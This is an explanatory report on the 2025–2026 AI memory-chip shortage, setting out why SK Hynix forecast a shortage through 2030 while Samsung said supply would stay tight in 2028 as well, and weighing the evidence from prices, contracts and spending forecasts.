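# Why SK Hynix and Samsung gave different dates for the AI memory shortage in October 2026

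## Memory chips and how the shortage arose

The AI memory shortage is a worldwide undersupply of memory chips. It started in the autumn of 2025, when companies building AI data centres began to order more memory than manufacturers could produce. Prices have since multiplied for phone and PC makers as well as for data centres. The two largest producers of DRAM, the main type of memory, are the South Korean companies Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix. At the end of October 2026, SK Hynix told investors that demand would exceed supply through 2030, while Samsung told them that supply would still be tight in 2028.

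### DRAM, NAND and HBM

DRAM is the fast working memory of servers, PCs and phones. Each cell holds one bit as an electric charge that leaks away within a fraction of a second, so the chip has to refresh it constantly and loses all its data when the power goes off. NAND flash traps its charge behind an insulating layer and keeps data for years without power. It is slower than DRAM but much cheaper per gigabyte, and is used in solid-state drives (SSDs), memory cards and phone storage.

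High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, consists of several DRAM chips stacked and connected by vertical wires. The stack sits right beside an AI processor, where a very wide connection can move far more data per second than an ordinary memory module can. All other DRAM is called conventional DRAM, including the DDR5 modules in servers and PCs and the low-power LPDDR chips in phones. Both types are made on the same silicon discs, called wafers, in the same kind of factory, called a fab. A maker can therefore shift output from one to the other, though a gigabyte of HBM uses more wafer area than a gigabyte of conventional DRAM.

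An AI server needs all three types. A language model generates its answer one fragment of a word at a time, and for each fragment the processor must read a large part of the model's stored numbers. Memory speed often limits how quickly the model can answer, which is why AI processors use HBM. The server's ordinary central processors (CPUs), which prepare data and run the programs that an AI agent calls on, use conventional DRAM. SSDs store the models and the documents they draw on.

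The market research firm Counterpoint Research, whose figures appeared in ifeng's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), found that AI installations in the cloud used to have four AI processors for every ordinary processor (CPU) and now have two, with the ratio moving towards one to one. In the newest server racks from the chip designer Nvidia, each CPU socket has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation.

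Three companies make most of the world's DRAM. In the third quarter of 2026 Samsung took 37.8% of DRAM revenue, SK Hynix 28.7% and the American company Micron 20.6%, according to figures from the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce, reported by 박 in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (2026). China's CXMT came fourth, with 9% according to Counterpoint. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make almost all HBM. SK Hynix led in HBM3E, the generation before the current HBM4, but Counterpoint expects Samsung to become the largest HBM supplier in 2027.

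NAND has more sellers. Samsung accounted for 25% of world shipments in the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix for 22% and China's YMTC for 14%, according to 권's *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (2026). Micron, Kioxia of Japan and Sandisk of the United States make most of the rest.

### What "shortage" means

The industry considers memory short when customers want more bits at current prices than makers can ship. Prices then rise and some orders go unfilled, as happened in early 2026. Orders for NAND far exceeded what the fabs could make, according to TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026), and even the leading PC companies, which had secured allocations of DRAM, saw their stocks shrink. Suppliers divided what they had based on their own estimates of each customer's real needs.

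Later in the year, high prices played a larger part in rationing memory. PC brands cut the size of the SSDs in their mainstream models, and smartphone makers bought only as much of some storage chips as they needed to stay on good terms with suppliers, according to TrendForce findings in Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). When a phone company buys less memory because of the price, the memory it forgoes no longer counts towards demand at that price. The gap between supply and demand can therefore narrow without any increase in production, which makes the end of a shortage harder to date than the opening of a factory.

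The size of a price rise also depends on whether one looks at contract or spot prices. Large customers negotiate contract prices, usually for a month or a quarter at a time. Smaller lots trade on the spot market, where prices change daily. On 27 November 2026 a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $60.33 on the spot market, according to 권, or about $3.77 per gigabit. The average for all DRAM in the third quarter was $1.90 per gigabit, according to Counterpoint. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different products and months, but a buyer without a contract was paying roughly double.

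Because prices swing so widely, makers and analysts prefer to measure supply and demand in bits. Bit growth is the yearly change in memory produced or demanded, measured in storage capacity rather than chips or money. Higher prices accounted for almost all of the growth in world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, while the bits shipped grew by only about 4%, according to Counterpoint figures reported by ifeng.

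Supply responds slowly because of lead time, the time from a decision to invest until the new capacity produces saleable chips. A new fab takes years because the company has to construct the building, fit out the dust-free clean room, install the machines and tune the process until enough of the chips work. Companies can add supply faster in other ways, such as moving an existing line to a finer process that gets more bits out of each wafer, but these methods add less. Kim Jaejune, an executive in Samsung's memory business, said supply would stay constrained because of the lead time of new factories, in remarks that Cyprus Mail reported in the spring of 2026. Counterpoint expects the main new fabs to start production only in 2028.

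Customers who fear they won't get enough memory can sign a long-term agreement, a supply contract that runs for several years. According to a TrendForce estimate reported by 박, price ceilings in these agreements apply to about half of the DRAM that customers are buying in the fourth quarter of 2026. These ceilings are one reason average prices have begun to rise more slowly.

### The memory cycle

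The industry has been through many shortages, and most have ended in a glut. One company's conventional DRAM does much the same job as another's, so when supply runs short, buyers bid against each other. The price can double while the cost of making the chip hardly changes, so nearly all of the increase becomes profit. Makers spend the profit on new fabs, and since they all face the same prices, they tend to order them at about the same time.

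The shortage continues for the next two years or so, and nervous customers order more than they need to build up stock. Then the new fabs open at about the same time, and output jumps just as customers who have stocked up cut their orders. Because a fab costs far more to build than to run, its owner keeps it busy even when prices are low, and prices collapse. Chipmakers then cut investment until growing demand has used up the spare capacity, and the next shortage can begin.

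The boom of 2017 and 2018 ended this way. Samsung's operating profit reached 17.6 trillion won in the third quarter of 2018, according to The Star's *Samsung expects Q4 operating profit to triple to record high*. By then cloud providers, the companies that run very large data centres and rent out computing, had bought heavily, and they began to use up their stocks. The contract price of a common 8-gigabit DDR4 chip fell from a little over $8 in September 2018 to under $3 in July 2019. Samsung's operating profit fell to 6.2 trillion won by the first quarter of 2019. Samsung did not beat its 2018 record until the last quarter of 2025, when it estimated a profit of 20 trillion won.

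### From autumn 2025 to autumn 2026

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron all lost money on memory in the 2023 slump and cut output. When AI spending rose sharply, they put much of their capacity into HBM, which left less for other kinds of memory. This had little effect at first, because demand for PCs and phones was modest. The shortage arose when the AI boom began to increase demand for conventional memory too.

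SK Hynix told investors in late October 2025 that memory makers were giving priority to HBM, which was holding back the supply of general-purpose chips. At the same time, customers were moving from training AI models to running them, and were spreading that work over general-purpose servers that need DDR5 and SSDs. SK Hynix's capacity for DRAM, NAND and HBM was "virtually sold out" through 2026, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand*. A day later, Samsung said demand in 2026 would exceed its supply even after its planned expansion, according to Reuters' *Samsung beefs up advanced chip output*.

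Forecasters initially underestimated how much prices would rise. TrendForce had expected contract prices for conventional DRAM to rise 8–13% in the last quarter of 2025, but in late October it raised this to 18–23% in *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025). It forecast a rise of 55–60% for the first quarter of 2026, then raised that to 90–95% within a month. By then, cloud providers were buying conventional server modules of many sizes for both ordinary and AI servers, as TrendForce explained in *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026).

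The shortage also spread from DRAM to NAND. TrendForce found in February that DRAM had become so profitable that makers converted some of their NAND lines to it, just as cloud providers were placing large orders for SSDs. According to forecasts in EMSNow's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26*, NAND prices would rise even faster than DRAM prices in the second quarter. TrendForce also noted in February that SSD buyers were stockpiling, as customers do in the middle of a memory cycle. This makes it difficult to tell how much of the demand reflects memory in use.

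The shortage greatly increased memory makers' profits. Samsung's chip division earned 53.7 trillion won in the first quarter of 2026, up from 1.1 trillion a year earlier, according to Cyprus Mail. For cloud providers, memory became one of the largest costs of building a data centre. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and NAND would account for 47% of the big providers' 2026 capital expenditure (spending on buildings and equipment).

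By summer, memory prices were rising more slowly, as TrendForce's forecasts for the four quarters of 2026 show. PC and smartphone makers were reaching the limit of what they could afford, according to the TrendForce survey in DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026). But suppliers were still moving capacity from PC memory to server memory, which kept supply tight even in the weaker parts of the market.

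| Quarter of 2026 | Conventional DRAM, change on previous quarter | NAND, change on previous quarter | Where the forecasts appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +90–95% | +55–60% | TrendForce |
| Second | +58–63% | +70–75% | EMSNow |
| Third | +13–18% | +10–15% | DRAMeXchange |
| Fourth | +10–15% | +8–13%, after a cut from +15–20% | Evertiq; 권 |

Multiplied together, the DRAM forecasts put the contract price at the end of 2026 at roughly four times its level a year before. Revenue suggests that the forecasts are about right. Worldwide DRAM sales rose from $53.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 3.6 times as much, while the forecasts up to that point imply that prices rose to between 3.4 and 3.8 times their earlier level. Edaily's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026), which relays a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, gives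 a smaller increase, to a little more than double the price at the end of 2025, probably because the Nikkei figure follows a narrower set of products.

The shortage began in HBM, but it now affects customers' bills most through ordinary server modules. HBM's share of DRAM revenue has fallen because DDR revenue grew faster. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, HBM revenue nearly doubled while DDR revenue rose by 500%, according to Counterpoint figures reported by ifeng.

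NAND and DRAM prices diverged in November 2026. The contract price of the general-purpose NAND used in memory cards and USB sticks fell 8% to $28.20, its first fall in 23 months, according to Eastmoney's *NAND合约价23个月来首次下跌！存储超级周期见顶之争升温* (2026). Customers had switched to other kinds of NAND because this kind was too expensive and too hard to get, Edaily's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026) reported. Chinese cloud providers also cut their SSD orders for 2027 by more than North American customers increased theirs. The Chinese providers had large stocks, could not get enough AI processors and were slow to earn money from AI, 권 writes.

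Some of the same Chinese companies also cut their server DRAM orders, but North American buyers bought the supply they gave up. PC DRAM prices rose for an eighth month in a row to another record, though more slowly than before because PC sales were weak.

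## What the two companies said and whether the dates conflict

SK Hynix and Samsung gave their forecasts a day apart, on their earnings calls for the third quarter of 2026. The two forecasts are compatible, because Samsung did not name a year when tight supply would end. Many news reports shortened Samsung's statement to "until 2028", which makes Samsung seem to predict relief two years earlier than SK Hynix did.

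### SK Hynix on 28 October

Kim Woo-hyun, SK Hynix's chief financial officer, gave the 2030 date in the prepared part of the call. Kim said supply would lag behind demand for some time because advanced production processes are hard to introduce and new factories take a long time to build. Kim expected this bottleneck to last to 2030, according to the transcript in 董's *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (2026).

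That transcript is an AI-assisted Chinese translation, so it is a poor guide to exact wording. A second Chinese version, in 东方财富网's *SK海力士财报会实录* (2026), differs from it on small points, such as fourth-quarter growth in SK Hynix's DRAM shipments (about 25% in one, about 20% in the other). Both give 2030 as the date for the shortage, and so does the company's written announcement, which 杨's *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元* (2026) appears to reproduce. According to 东方财富网, management repeated the date later in the call, when an analyst asked whether AI demand would last.

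English-language reports differed on whether SK Hynix expected the shortage to last "through 2030" or "until 2030". Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reported that the company expected demand to outstrip supply "through 2030", and Nam's *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (2026) also used "through". Xinhua's *SK hynix smashes records in Q3 revenue, profit amid global AI boom* (2026) reported that the shortage would persist "until 2030". Ganglani's *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026) has "until" in the headline but "could persist through 2030" in the text, where "could" also makes the forecast sound less certain.

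The choice of word can shift the date by a year, since a shortage that lasts "until 2030" might end when 2030 begins. The Korean particle 까지 can mean either "until" or "through", which probably explains the split. SK Hynix seems to have meant that the shortage would last through all of 2030. On the same call, it said its DRAM and HBM were sold out for the next three years, "2029년까지", according to the Korean quotation in 권 and 박's *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (2026). Counting from 2027, that is three years only if 2029 is included. The company's chief executive had also spoken of the end of 2030 in August.

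News reports often put two other figures from the call beside the 2030 forecast, but both are narrower. The 2030 forecast covers the whole memory market, while the statement that production is sold out through 2029 applies only to SK Hynix's own DRAM and HBM. That statement also includes orders that customers had not yet signed. 董 reports that long-term agreements covered a little over half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028, and that management added the volumes it was still negotiating, which it thought very likely to become orders.

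Answering a question about HBM, SK Hynix's management also said that customers wanted more than twice as much as the company could supply. The title of 董's article turns this into a general claim that demand is double supply. If that were true of all memory, the shortage would be far deeper than anything Kim Woo-hyun described.

### Samsung on 29 October

Samsung expected unprecedentedly strong demand for memory in 2027, because of the race to build AI infrastructure and the spread of personal AI agents. Based on "the opinions of various market research firms", it said this tight supply would continue "in 2028 as well". The Korean wording appears in 권's *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수* (2026).

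권 attributes the sentence to the company without naming a speaker. Two executives, chief financial officer Park Soon-cheol and Kim Jaejune of the memory business, discussed the memory market in their prepared remarks, according to 东方财富网's *三星电子财报会实录* (2026). Neither discussed the market beyond 2027. The sentence about 2028 therefore probably came in the question-and-answer session, and probably from Kim, the only memory executive Samsung introduced on the call.

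The sentence also reads like a reply to an analyst worried about a coming glut, because Samsung went on to explain why the industry's higher capital expenditure in 2027 would add little to output in 2028. If it was a reply, the analyst may have chosen the year 2028.

Samsung committed itself less than SK Hynix had, because it attributed its forecast to outside researchers. SK Hynix gave the 2030 date as its own expectation and cited market researchers only for the growth of AI spending. Samsung's sentence does not name the research firms, so investors could not check how many of them agreed or how far ahead they had looked. Samsung clearly found the researchers' view plausible, since it added reasons of its own, the long lead time of new factories and the growing wafer area that HBM needs.

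Samsung's wording was also a little milder. It called supply "tight", which can mean that customers still get most of what they order, whereas SK Hynix spoke of demand exceeding supply. The difference probably matters little, because Samsung said "this" tight supply would continue, referring back to 2027, when Park expected memory demand to be far above supply.

### How "in 2028 as well" became "until 2028"

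The wording changed within 권's report. The headline has Samsung's phrase, 2028년에도, "in 2028 as well", but the first sentence has 2028년까지, "until 2028" or "through 2028". Later that day, 권's round-up of the call, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (2026), used "in 2028 as well" again. Other outlets used only "until 2028". *메모리 홀로 110조···삼성전자 107조 영업익의 그림자* (고, 2026) reports that Samsung predicted a shortage lasting until 2028, and the headline of 东方财富网's transcript gives the same date.

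These writers may all have understood Samsung correctly. A shortage that continues in 2028 lasts through 2028, and a Korean reader could take 까지 in that sense. But when the phrase appears alone in a headline, or in translation beside SK Hynix's 2030, readers take 2028 as the date the shortage ends.

Some reports gave a third date for Samsung, 2027. Fortune's *AI's insatiable appetite for chips helps Samsung* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that supply would lag "through 2027". Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026) gave only the outlook for 2027, when Samsung expected AI-driven demand to far exceed the industry's supply. Both match the prepared remarks, which covered nothing after 2027. A reader comparing headlines on 29 October could thus have concluded that Samsung expected the shortage to end in 2027 or in 2028, although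 Samsung had predicted neither.

### Whether both forecasts can be true

A forecast that supply will still be tight in 2028 sets a minimum length for the shortage. It would be wrong if supply caught up before 2028, but the shortage could end in 2029, 2030 or 2035 without contradicting it.

SK Hynix made the larger claim, that demand will exceed supply every year through 2030. If SK Hynix is right, Samsung will be right too, because a shortage through 2030 includes 2028. But if supply catches up in 2029, Samsung will have been right and SK Hynix wrong, so SK Hynix's forecast is riskier. The two companies would contradict each other only if Samsung had said that supply would catch up before the end of 2030.

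It is less clear whether SK Hynix meant 2030 as an end date. Taken literally, "through 2030" leaves 2031 open. In July 2026 the company had said that demand would stay above its capacity "even beyond 2030", which suggests that it did not expect the shortage to end when 2030 did. SK Hynix may also have named 2030 because its figures went no further. The forecast that Kim Woo-hyun cited for the AI data centre market, growth of about 40% a year, also ended in 2030.

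Investors could reasonably infer from Samsung's silence about 2029 and 2030 that it was less sure about those years than SK Hynix, which had named 2030 the day before. An equally confident company might have matched that date. But the silence is weak evidence if Samsung was answering a question about 2028. Samsung was willing to discuss 2030 on the same call, where it said it was getting closer to its goal of placing 60–70% of that year's capacity under long-term agreements, according to 권's round-up. That goal doesn't show what Samsung expected, since such agreements are useful to a seller in a shortage and even more useful in a glut.

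### How the forecasts changed over a year

The two companies' dates already differed in July 2026, before the October calls. Both companies had been moving their dates back since the shortage began.

| Date | Company | Forecast | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | SK Hynix | Supply tight through 2027 | HBM |
| October 2025 | Samsung | Demand above supply in 2026 | Samsung's own supply |
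| April 2026 | Samsung | Shortage to deepen in 2027 | Memory |
| July 2026 | SK Hynix | 2027 the worst year; demand above capacity "even beyond 2030" | Capacity figure: SK Hynix only |
| July 2026 | Samsung | No significant added supply likely through 2028 | Memory supply |
| August 2026 | SK Hynix | Shortage through the end of 2030 | Memory |
| 28 October 2026 | SK Hynix | Demand above supply through 2030 | Memory, both DRAM and NAND |
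| 29 October 2026 | Samsung | Supply tight in 2028 as well | Memory |

The wording of SK Hynix's October 2025 statement changed in the same way as Samsung's did a year later. The Korea Times reported that the company expected HBM supply to be tight "even in 2027". In the headline of Asiae's *SK Hynix* (2025), this became a shortage that would continue "through 2027". Any reading of 2027 as an end date was soon outdated, because within nine months SK Hynix was talking about the years after 2030. Its 2025 forecast for 2027 also covered only HBM, whereas its forecast by October 2026 covered memory in general.

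The two companies' dates differ most clearly in their July statements, but those statements measured different things. SK Hynix compared demand with its own capacity, and a single company can be short of capacity for years while its competitors have chips to spare. Samsung talked only about supply. If little new capacity arrives before the end of 2028, the shortage will continue unless demand falls, which could happen if AI companies cut their orders. In October Samsung accounted for demand as well, saying that the market itself would stay tight in 2028.

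Kwak Noh-jung, SK Hynix's chief executive, was the most open about the uncertainty. On 27 August, after a groundbreaking ceremony for an AI memory packaging plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, reporters asked Kwak how long the shortage would last. Kwak answered that nobody knew exactly, but that there were no clear signs of a downturn and SK Hynix expected the shortage to last through the end of 2030. Borecraft's *SK hynix CEO says the memory shortage runs through the end of 2030* (2026) relays the exchange from a report by the Korean news agency Newsis. Kwak also described what the next downturn would look like, and so evidently expected one eventually. By the time Kim Woo-hyun gave the same year in October, most coverage no longer included the remark that nobody knew.

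Samsung's forecasts reached one year ahead in October 2025 and April 2026, and about two years ahead in July and October 2026. SK Hynix has forecast four years ahead since the summer. Part of the difference between 2028 and 2030 may therefore come from how far ahead each company is willing to forecast in public, rather than from different views of the market.

### Where NAND fits in

In October, neither company gave separate dates for DRAM and NAND. SK Hynix's outlook clearly included both, since Kim Woo-hyun expected the demand that suppliers can meet to grow in 2027 by around 25% for DRAM and a little under 20% for NAND. But management mentioned only DRAM and HBM when it said production was sold out through 2029.

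Samsung also referred to memory as a whole, but one of its two reasons, the wafer area that HBM needs, applies only to DRAM. The companies therefore gave less support for their dates for NAND than for DRAM. NAND and DRAM prices diverged in November, after both calls, so either forecast could still prove right for DRAM and wrong for some kinds of NAND.

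## SK Hynix's case for a shortage through 2030

SK Hynix expects AI companies to buy more memory every year for the rest of the decade, and memory makers to add capacity too slowly to keep up. Kim Woo-hyun, its chief financial officer, argued this on the October call. The company's English press release presented the argument under the heading "Memory supply shortage to persist through 2030", according to TechRadar's *'Supply shortage to persist through 2030'. Memory crisis could last until 2030*.

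Kim's supply-side reasons, difficult new processes and slow factory construction, explain a shortage in 2027 and 2028 better than one in 2030, because a fab started in 2026 should be producing chips well before 2030. For the shortage to last through 2030, demand has to grow fast enough to absorb the new fabs' output too. The later years of the forecast therefore depend mainly on AI spending.

### The demand forecast

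Kim described a virtuous circle in which AI raises productivity and brings in revenue in software development, customer service and search, so people use it more and the companies that run it build more data centres. According to the transcript in 董, AI agents add to the load because an agent that works for a long time with several tools needs more computing and produces more data to move and store.

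Some of that data is the KV cache, a record of the text a model has already processed, which saves it from processing the whole text again for every new word. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of users, and HBM and DRAM are too expensive and too small to hold all of it. SK Hynix therefore expects customers to move part of it to SSDs, which would create new demand for NAND, according to 东方财富网.

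Citing market researchers, Kim said that the world's cloud providers would increase their capital expenditure by more than 60% in 2027 and more than double the power capacity they had secured. Kim also expected the market for AI data-centre infrastructure to grow by about 40% a year to 2030.

At 40% a year from 2026, that market would be 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4, or about 3.8 times as large in 2030. Over four years, modest differences in the yearly rate lead to very different results:

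| Growth per year | Size in 2030 (2026 = 1) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.1 |
| 25% | 2.4 |
| 30% | 2.9 |
| 40% | 3.8 |

A single bad year would also make a large difference. If the market stood still in 2028 and grew by 40% in each of the other three years, it would reach only 2.7 times its 2026 size by 2030. Kim's figures do leave some room for growth to slow. If infrastructure grew by 60% in 2027, in line with cloud providers' spending, it would need to grow by only about 34% a year after that to reach the same level in 2030 as steady 40% growth would.

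Kim expected strong growth even if some investors cut back, because ordinary companies and governments had joined the few technology giants that paid for the first wave of AI data centres. Management added that when one investor reduces its demand, others increase theirs, according to 이데일리's *AI수요 충분히 견조…2030년까지 메모리 공급 부족* (2026).

Early evidence for this claim was mixed. In November, orders from North American buyers made up for the Chinese cloud providers' cuts in server DRAM, but not for their cuts in SSDs.

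South Korea's central bank also found that the country's chip exports had become more dependent on a few countries and companies, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (2026). SK Hynix could still be right about the final buyers. A European government that orders AI servers may well get processors designed in the United States and assembled in Taiwan, so its money reaches South Korea through the same few companies.

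SK Hynix expects self-driving cars and robots to add to demand in the longer term. Kim gave no volumes or dates for them, so this expectation is weak evidence for a shortage in any particular year before 2031.

### Why spending is not the same as bits

Infrastructure spending covers land, buildings, power, cooling and processors as well as memory, so it can nearly quadruple without memory purchases doing the same. Some of the increase may also reflect higher prices, since memory now costs far more per bit than it did a year ago.

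TrendForce estimated in August that memory would take 47% of the big cloud providers' 2026 capital expenditure. If that share stays the same in 2027, a 60% rise in total spending means a 60% rise in spending on memory. TrendForce's quarterly forecasts also imply that conventional DRAM costs about 27% more at the end of 2026 than it did on average over the year. By this rough calculation, 60% more money would buy only about 25% more memory in 2027, even if prices stop rising at the end of 2026.

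That is close to the growth in DRAM supply that SK Hynix expects for 2027. By this calculation, a 60% rise in spending would roughly keep prices at their current level, about four times that of late 2025. Prices would rise much further only if cloud providers spent an even larger share of their budgets on memory or other buyers bid more. The calculation ignores HBM, which is priced separately, and the price ceilings in long-term agreements.

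### The 2027 growth figure

The two Chinese transcripts differ on how fast Kim expected DRAM to grow in 2027. 董 has "mid 20%", with the English words in brackets, while 东方财富网 has "above 20%". The first figure is probably more exact, because 东方财富网 also has the lower figure for fourth-quarter shipments and its translator seems to have rounded the same expression down both times. For NAND, 董 has "high 10%", a literal translation of the Korean expression for the high teens.

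Kim called this the growth in demand that could be realised given actual supply, and expected it to be similar to growth in 2026. It is therefore a forecast of how much memory customers will get, not how much they want. A cloud provider that wants 50% more DRAM but can get only 25% more counts as 25% growth. During a shortage, demand measured this way grows at the same rate as supply. The figure therefore cannot show how large the shortage is, and the gap between it and the 60% growth in spending is not evidence that the need for memory is slowing.

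A year earlier, SK Hynix forecast similar growth of more than 20% in its own DRAM shipments for 2026, according to The Star's *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix offers bullish outlook after record quarterly profit* (2025). The industry seems to have grown more slowly for at least part of the year, since Counterpoint's figure for the third quarter was only about 4%. If supply growth falls short of the mid-20s in 2027 as well, customers will get even less than Kim suggested.

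### How much SK Hynix has sold

SK Hynix called its DRAM and HBM "effectively sold out" through 2029, although signed contracts covered just over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The rest was still under negotiation, based on customers' specific purchase plans. By October the company had long-term agreements with 14 customers, up from about ten in July, usually for five years.

SK Hynix also said that it would keep a similar share of its capacity under contract in later years and use the rest flexibly as the market changed, according to 박's *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판"* (2026). Because the rest is not yet sold, management seems to have meant by "effectively sold out" (사실상 완판) that it expected to find a buyer for every chip.

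This weakens the claim as evidence for the forecast. The signed half shows that large customers expect to need a lot of memory for years, especially since some contracts require deposits. But a customer with only a purchase plan can drop it if AI spending slows or Samsung offers a better price. The unsigned half will sell as planned only if demand stays strong, which is what SK Hynix is trying to show.

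SK Hynix made a similar claim in October 2025, when it said its 2026 capacity was virtually sold out, and the shortage that followed proved it right. But the new claim extends three years ahead instead of one.

Reports also disagreed about which products the claim covered. 이데일리 said in a headline that DRAM and NAND were sold out through 2029. The direct quotation in 권 and 박 refers to DRAM and HBM, as do both Chinese transcripts, so the headline is probably a mistake.

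### Whether customers are over-ordering

SK Hynix's customers asked for more than twice as much HBM as the company could supply, according to 권's *SK하이닉스 "HBM 12단→8단 하향은 공급 부족 때문…고객 주문 2배"* (2026). Management's figure refers to requests rather than signed orders. The company had already agreed on 2027 volumes and prices with its main HBM customers, so much of what they requested beyond those volumes will probably go unfilled.

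Customers have a reason to ask for more memory than they need during a shortage. Suppose they need 100 stacks of HBM in total and suppliers can make 100, but each customer expects to receive only half of what it asks for. Together they will ask for 200, so suppliers will see demand at twice supply even though they could meet every real need. A large buyer can also ask SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for the same stacks, planning to buy from whichever can deliver, and all three will count the request as demand.

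A customer can request a very large amount of memory before placing an order. In October 2025, OpenAI signed a letter of intent with SK Hynix for Stargate, its $500 billion data-centre venture with Oracle and SoftBank. SK Hynix said the request was more than twice the world's HBM production capacity at the time, measured in wafers, according to The Korea Times. A letter of intent usually commits neither side to a purchase.

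Evidence of over-buying is clearer in storage than in HBM. TrendForce found SSD buyers stockpiling in February 2026, and Chinese cloud providers cut their orders in November partly because of large stocks. HBM is less useful to hoard because each generation suits particular processors, so a customer may have no use for leftover stacks when the next generation arrives.

SK Hynix tries to limit the risk by considering customers' finances when it estimates how much they will really buy, according to 东方财富网. It also asks some of them for deposits. These measures make signed orders more reliable, but customers can still inflate requests that cost them nothing. "More than twice" is therefore safest to read as an upper limit on the HBM shortage. Real demand could be well below that and still exceed supply.

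### Shorter HBM stacks

Some customers have been moving from HBM stacks with 12 layers of DRAM to stacks with eight. Chinese media reported that Nvidia was one of them, according to 董. An eight-layer stack has a third fewer DRAM dies, so investors worried that AI processors would need less memory than SK Hynix had planned for.

SK Hynix interpreted the change as a sign of scarcity. Customers had a limited supply of HBM and wanted to build as many AI processors as possible, so they divided the same amount of memory among more stacks. Management also said that larger dies would make up much of the difference when a customer moved from 12-layer HBM4 to eight-layer HBM4E. Each die would need 50% more capacity to make up all of it. With a third more, for example, the eight-layer stack would hold about 11% less.

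Supplying the same amount of memory in shorter stacks takes more work after the DRAM is finished. If the DRAM dies stay the same, it requires one and a half times as many stacks, and each stack needs its own assembly, testing and base die, the chip at the bottom that connects it to the processor. SK Hynix said it had already allowed for this in its production plans.

In November, SK Hynix was talking to suppliers about ordering more HBM4 equipment, mainly for packaging and testing, according to 권's *AI 불확실 우려에도 수요 견고…SK하이닉스, HBM4 생산능력 더 키운다* (2026). It planned to have the equipment running in the first half of 2027. These plans fit the company's explanation and suggest that it is prepared to spend money based on its view of HBM demand.

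The explanation holds as long as HBM limits how many AI processors customers can build, because they will buy every stack they can get, whatever its height. But if electricity or finished data centres become the limit, the number of processors will stop rising, and customers will buy less HBM if the stacks are smaller. The change has also shown that AI companies can manage with less memory per processor when it is scarce or expensive, so demand is less rigid than a forecast based on data-centre growth suggests.

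### The Bank of Korea's warning

In late October the Bank of Korea estimated that if the large American technology companies slowed their AI spending in 2027, South Korea's chip exports would be $50–100 billion lower than it had forecast, and economic growth would be about 0.4 percentage points lower. For this pessimistic scenario, the bank assumed that chip prices would fall by 10%, according to 冯's *AI“金丝雀”拉响警报* (2026).

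South Korea's chip exports reached $56.4 billion in October, according to The Korea Times, a rate of about $680 billion a year. A 10% fall in price would reduce that by about $68 billion, which is within the bank's range for the loss. The loss could therefore occur with little or no fall in the quantity of chips sold.

The scenario is also mild by the memory industry's standards. The contract price of a common DRAM chip fell by more than 60% between September 2018 and July 2019. A 10% fall from the price at the end of 2026 would leave conventional DRAM at about 3.6 times its price at the end of 2025. SK Hynix's forecast could still hold after such a fall, but a real memory slump would be much worse.

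The Bank of Korea was not predicting such a slowdown. In July it had rejected fears that the chip cycle had peaked and said that supply was still growing slowly, according to The Korea Times' *BOK sees AI-driven chip supercycle continuing, dismisses 'peak-out' concerns* (2026). By the end of November it was more cautious, and named cuts in American technology companies' capital spending and falling memory prices among the risks South Korea needed to assess.

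### Cloud providers' spending in 2027

The bank's October document also estimated capital expenditure by Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. 冯 gives the combined totals as $40 billion for 2025, about $80 billion for 2026 and $110 billion for 2027, but these are almost certainly ten times too small. 冯 also quotes Nicole Gorton-Caratelli of Bloomberg Economics, who estimated that Amazon and four other leading companies would commit more than $1.6 trillion to AI between 2023 and 2027.

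With the missing zero restored, the five companies' spending doubles to about $800 billion in 2026 and then grows about 38% to $1.1 trillion in 2027. Kim cited a figure of more than 60% a day later. His figure covered cloud providers worldwide, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Even if other providers accounted for a quarter of all spending, they would have to more than double it in 2027 for the world total to rise 60%. The two forecasts more likely reflect different views of how much the same companies will spend.

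If cloud providers' budgets grow by 38% and memory's share stays the same, they can buy 25% more memory only if its average price is no more than about 10% above the 2026 average. Prices at the end of 2026 are already higher than that and would have to fall by about 14%. They could stay where they are if the providers spent a larger share of their budgets on memory or if other buyers bought the memory that the providers didn't.

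### Replies to fears of a slowdown

In July some investors worried that AI companies were paying for one another's growth. Nvidia and others had announced plans to help finance and lease data centres that would buy their chips, a practice critics call circular financing. SK Hynix replied that technology companies that leased out data centres were starting to earn money from equipment they had already built, and that more efficient models would let the same equipment serve more users, according to 박 and 권's *SK하이닉스 "10여개 고객과 5년 LTA"⋯AI 메모리 공급부족 장기화 전망* (2026). But more efficient models could also hurt SK Hynix, because AI companies would need less new equipment unless usage grew faster than efficiency.

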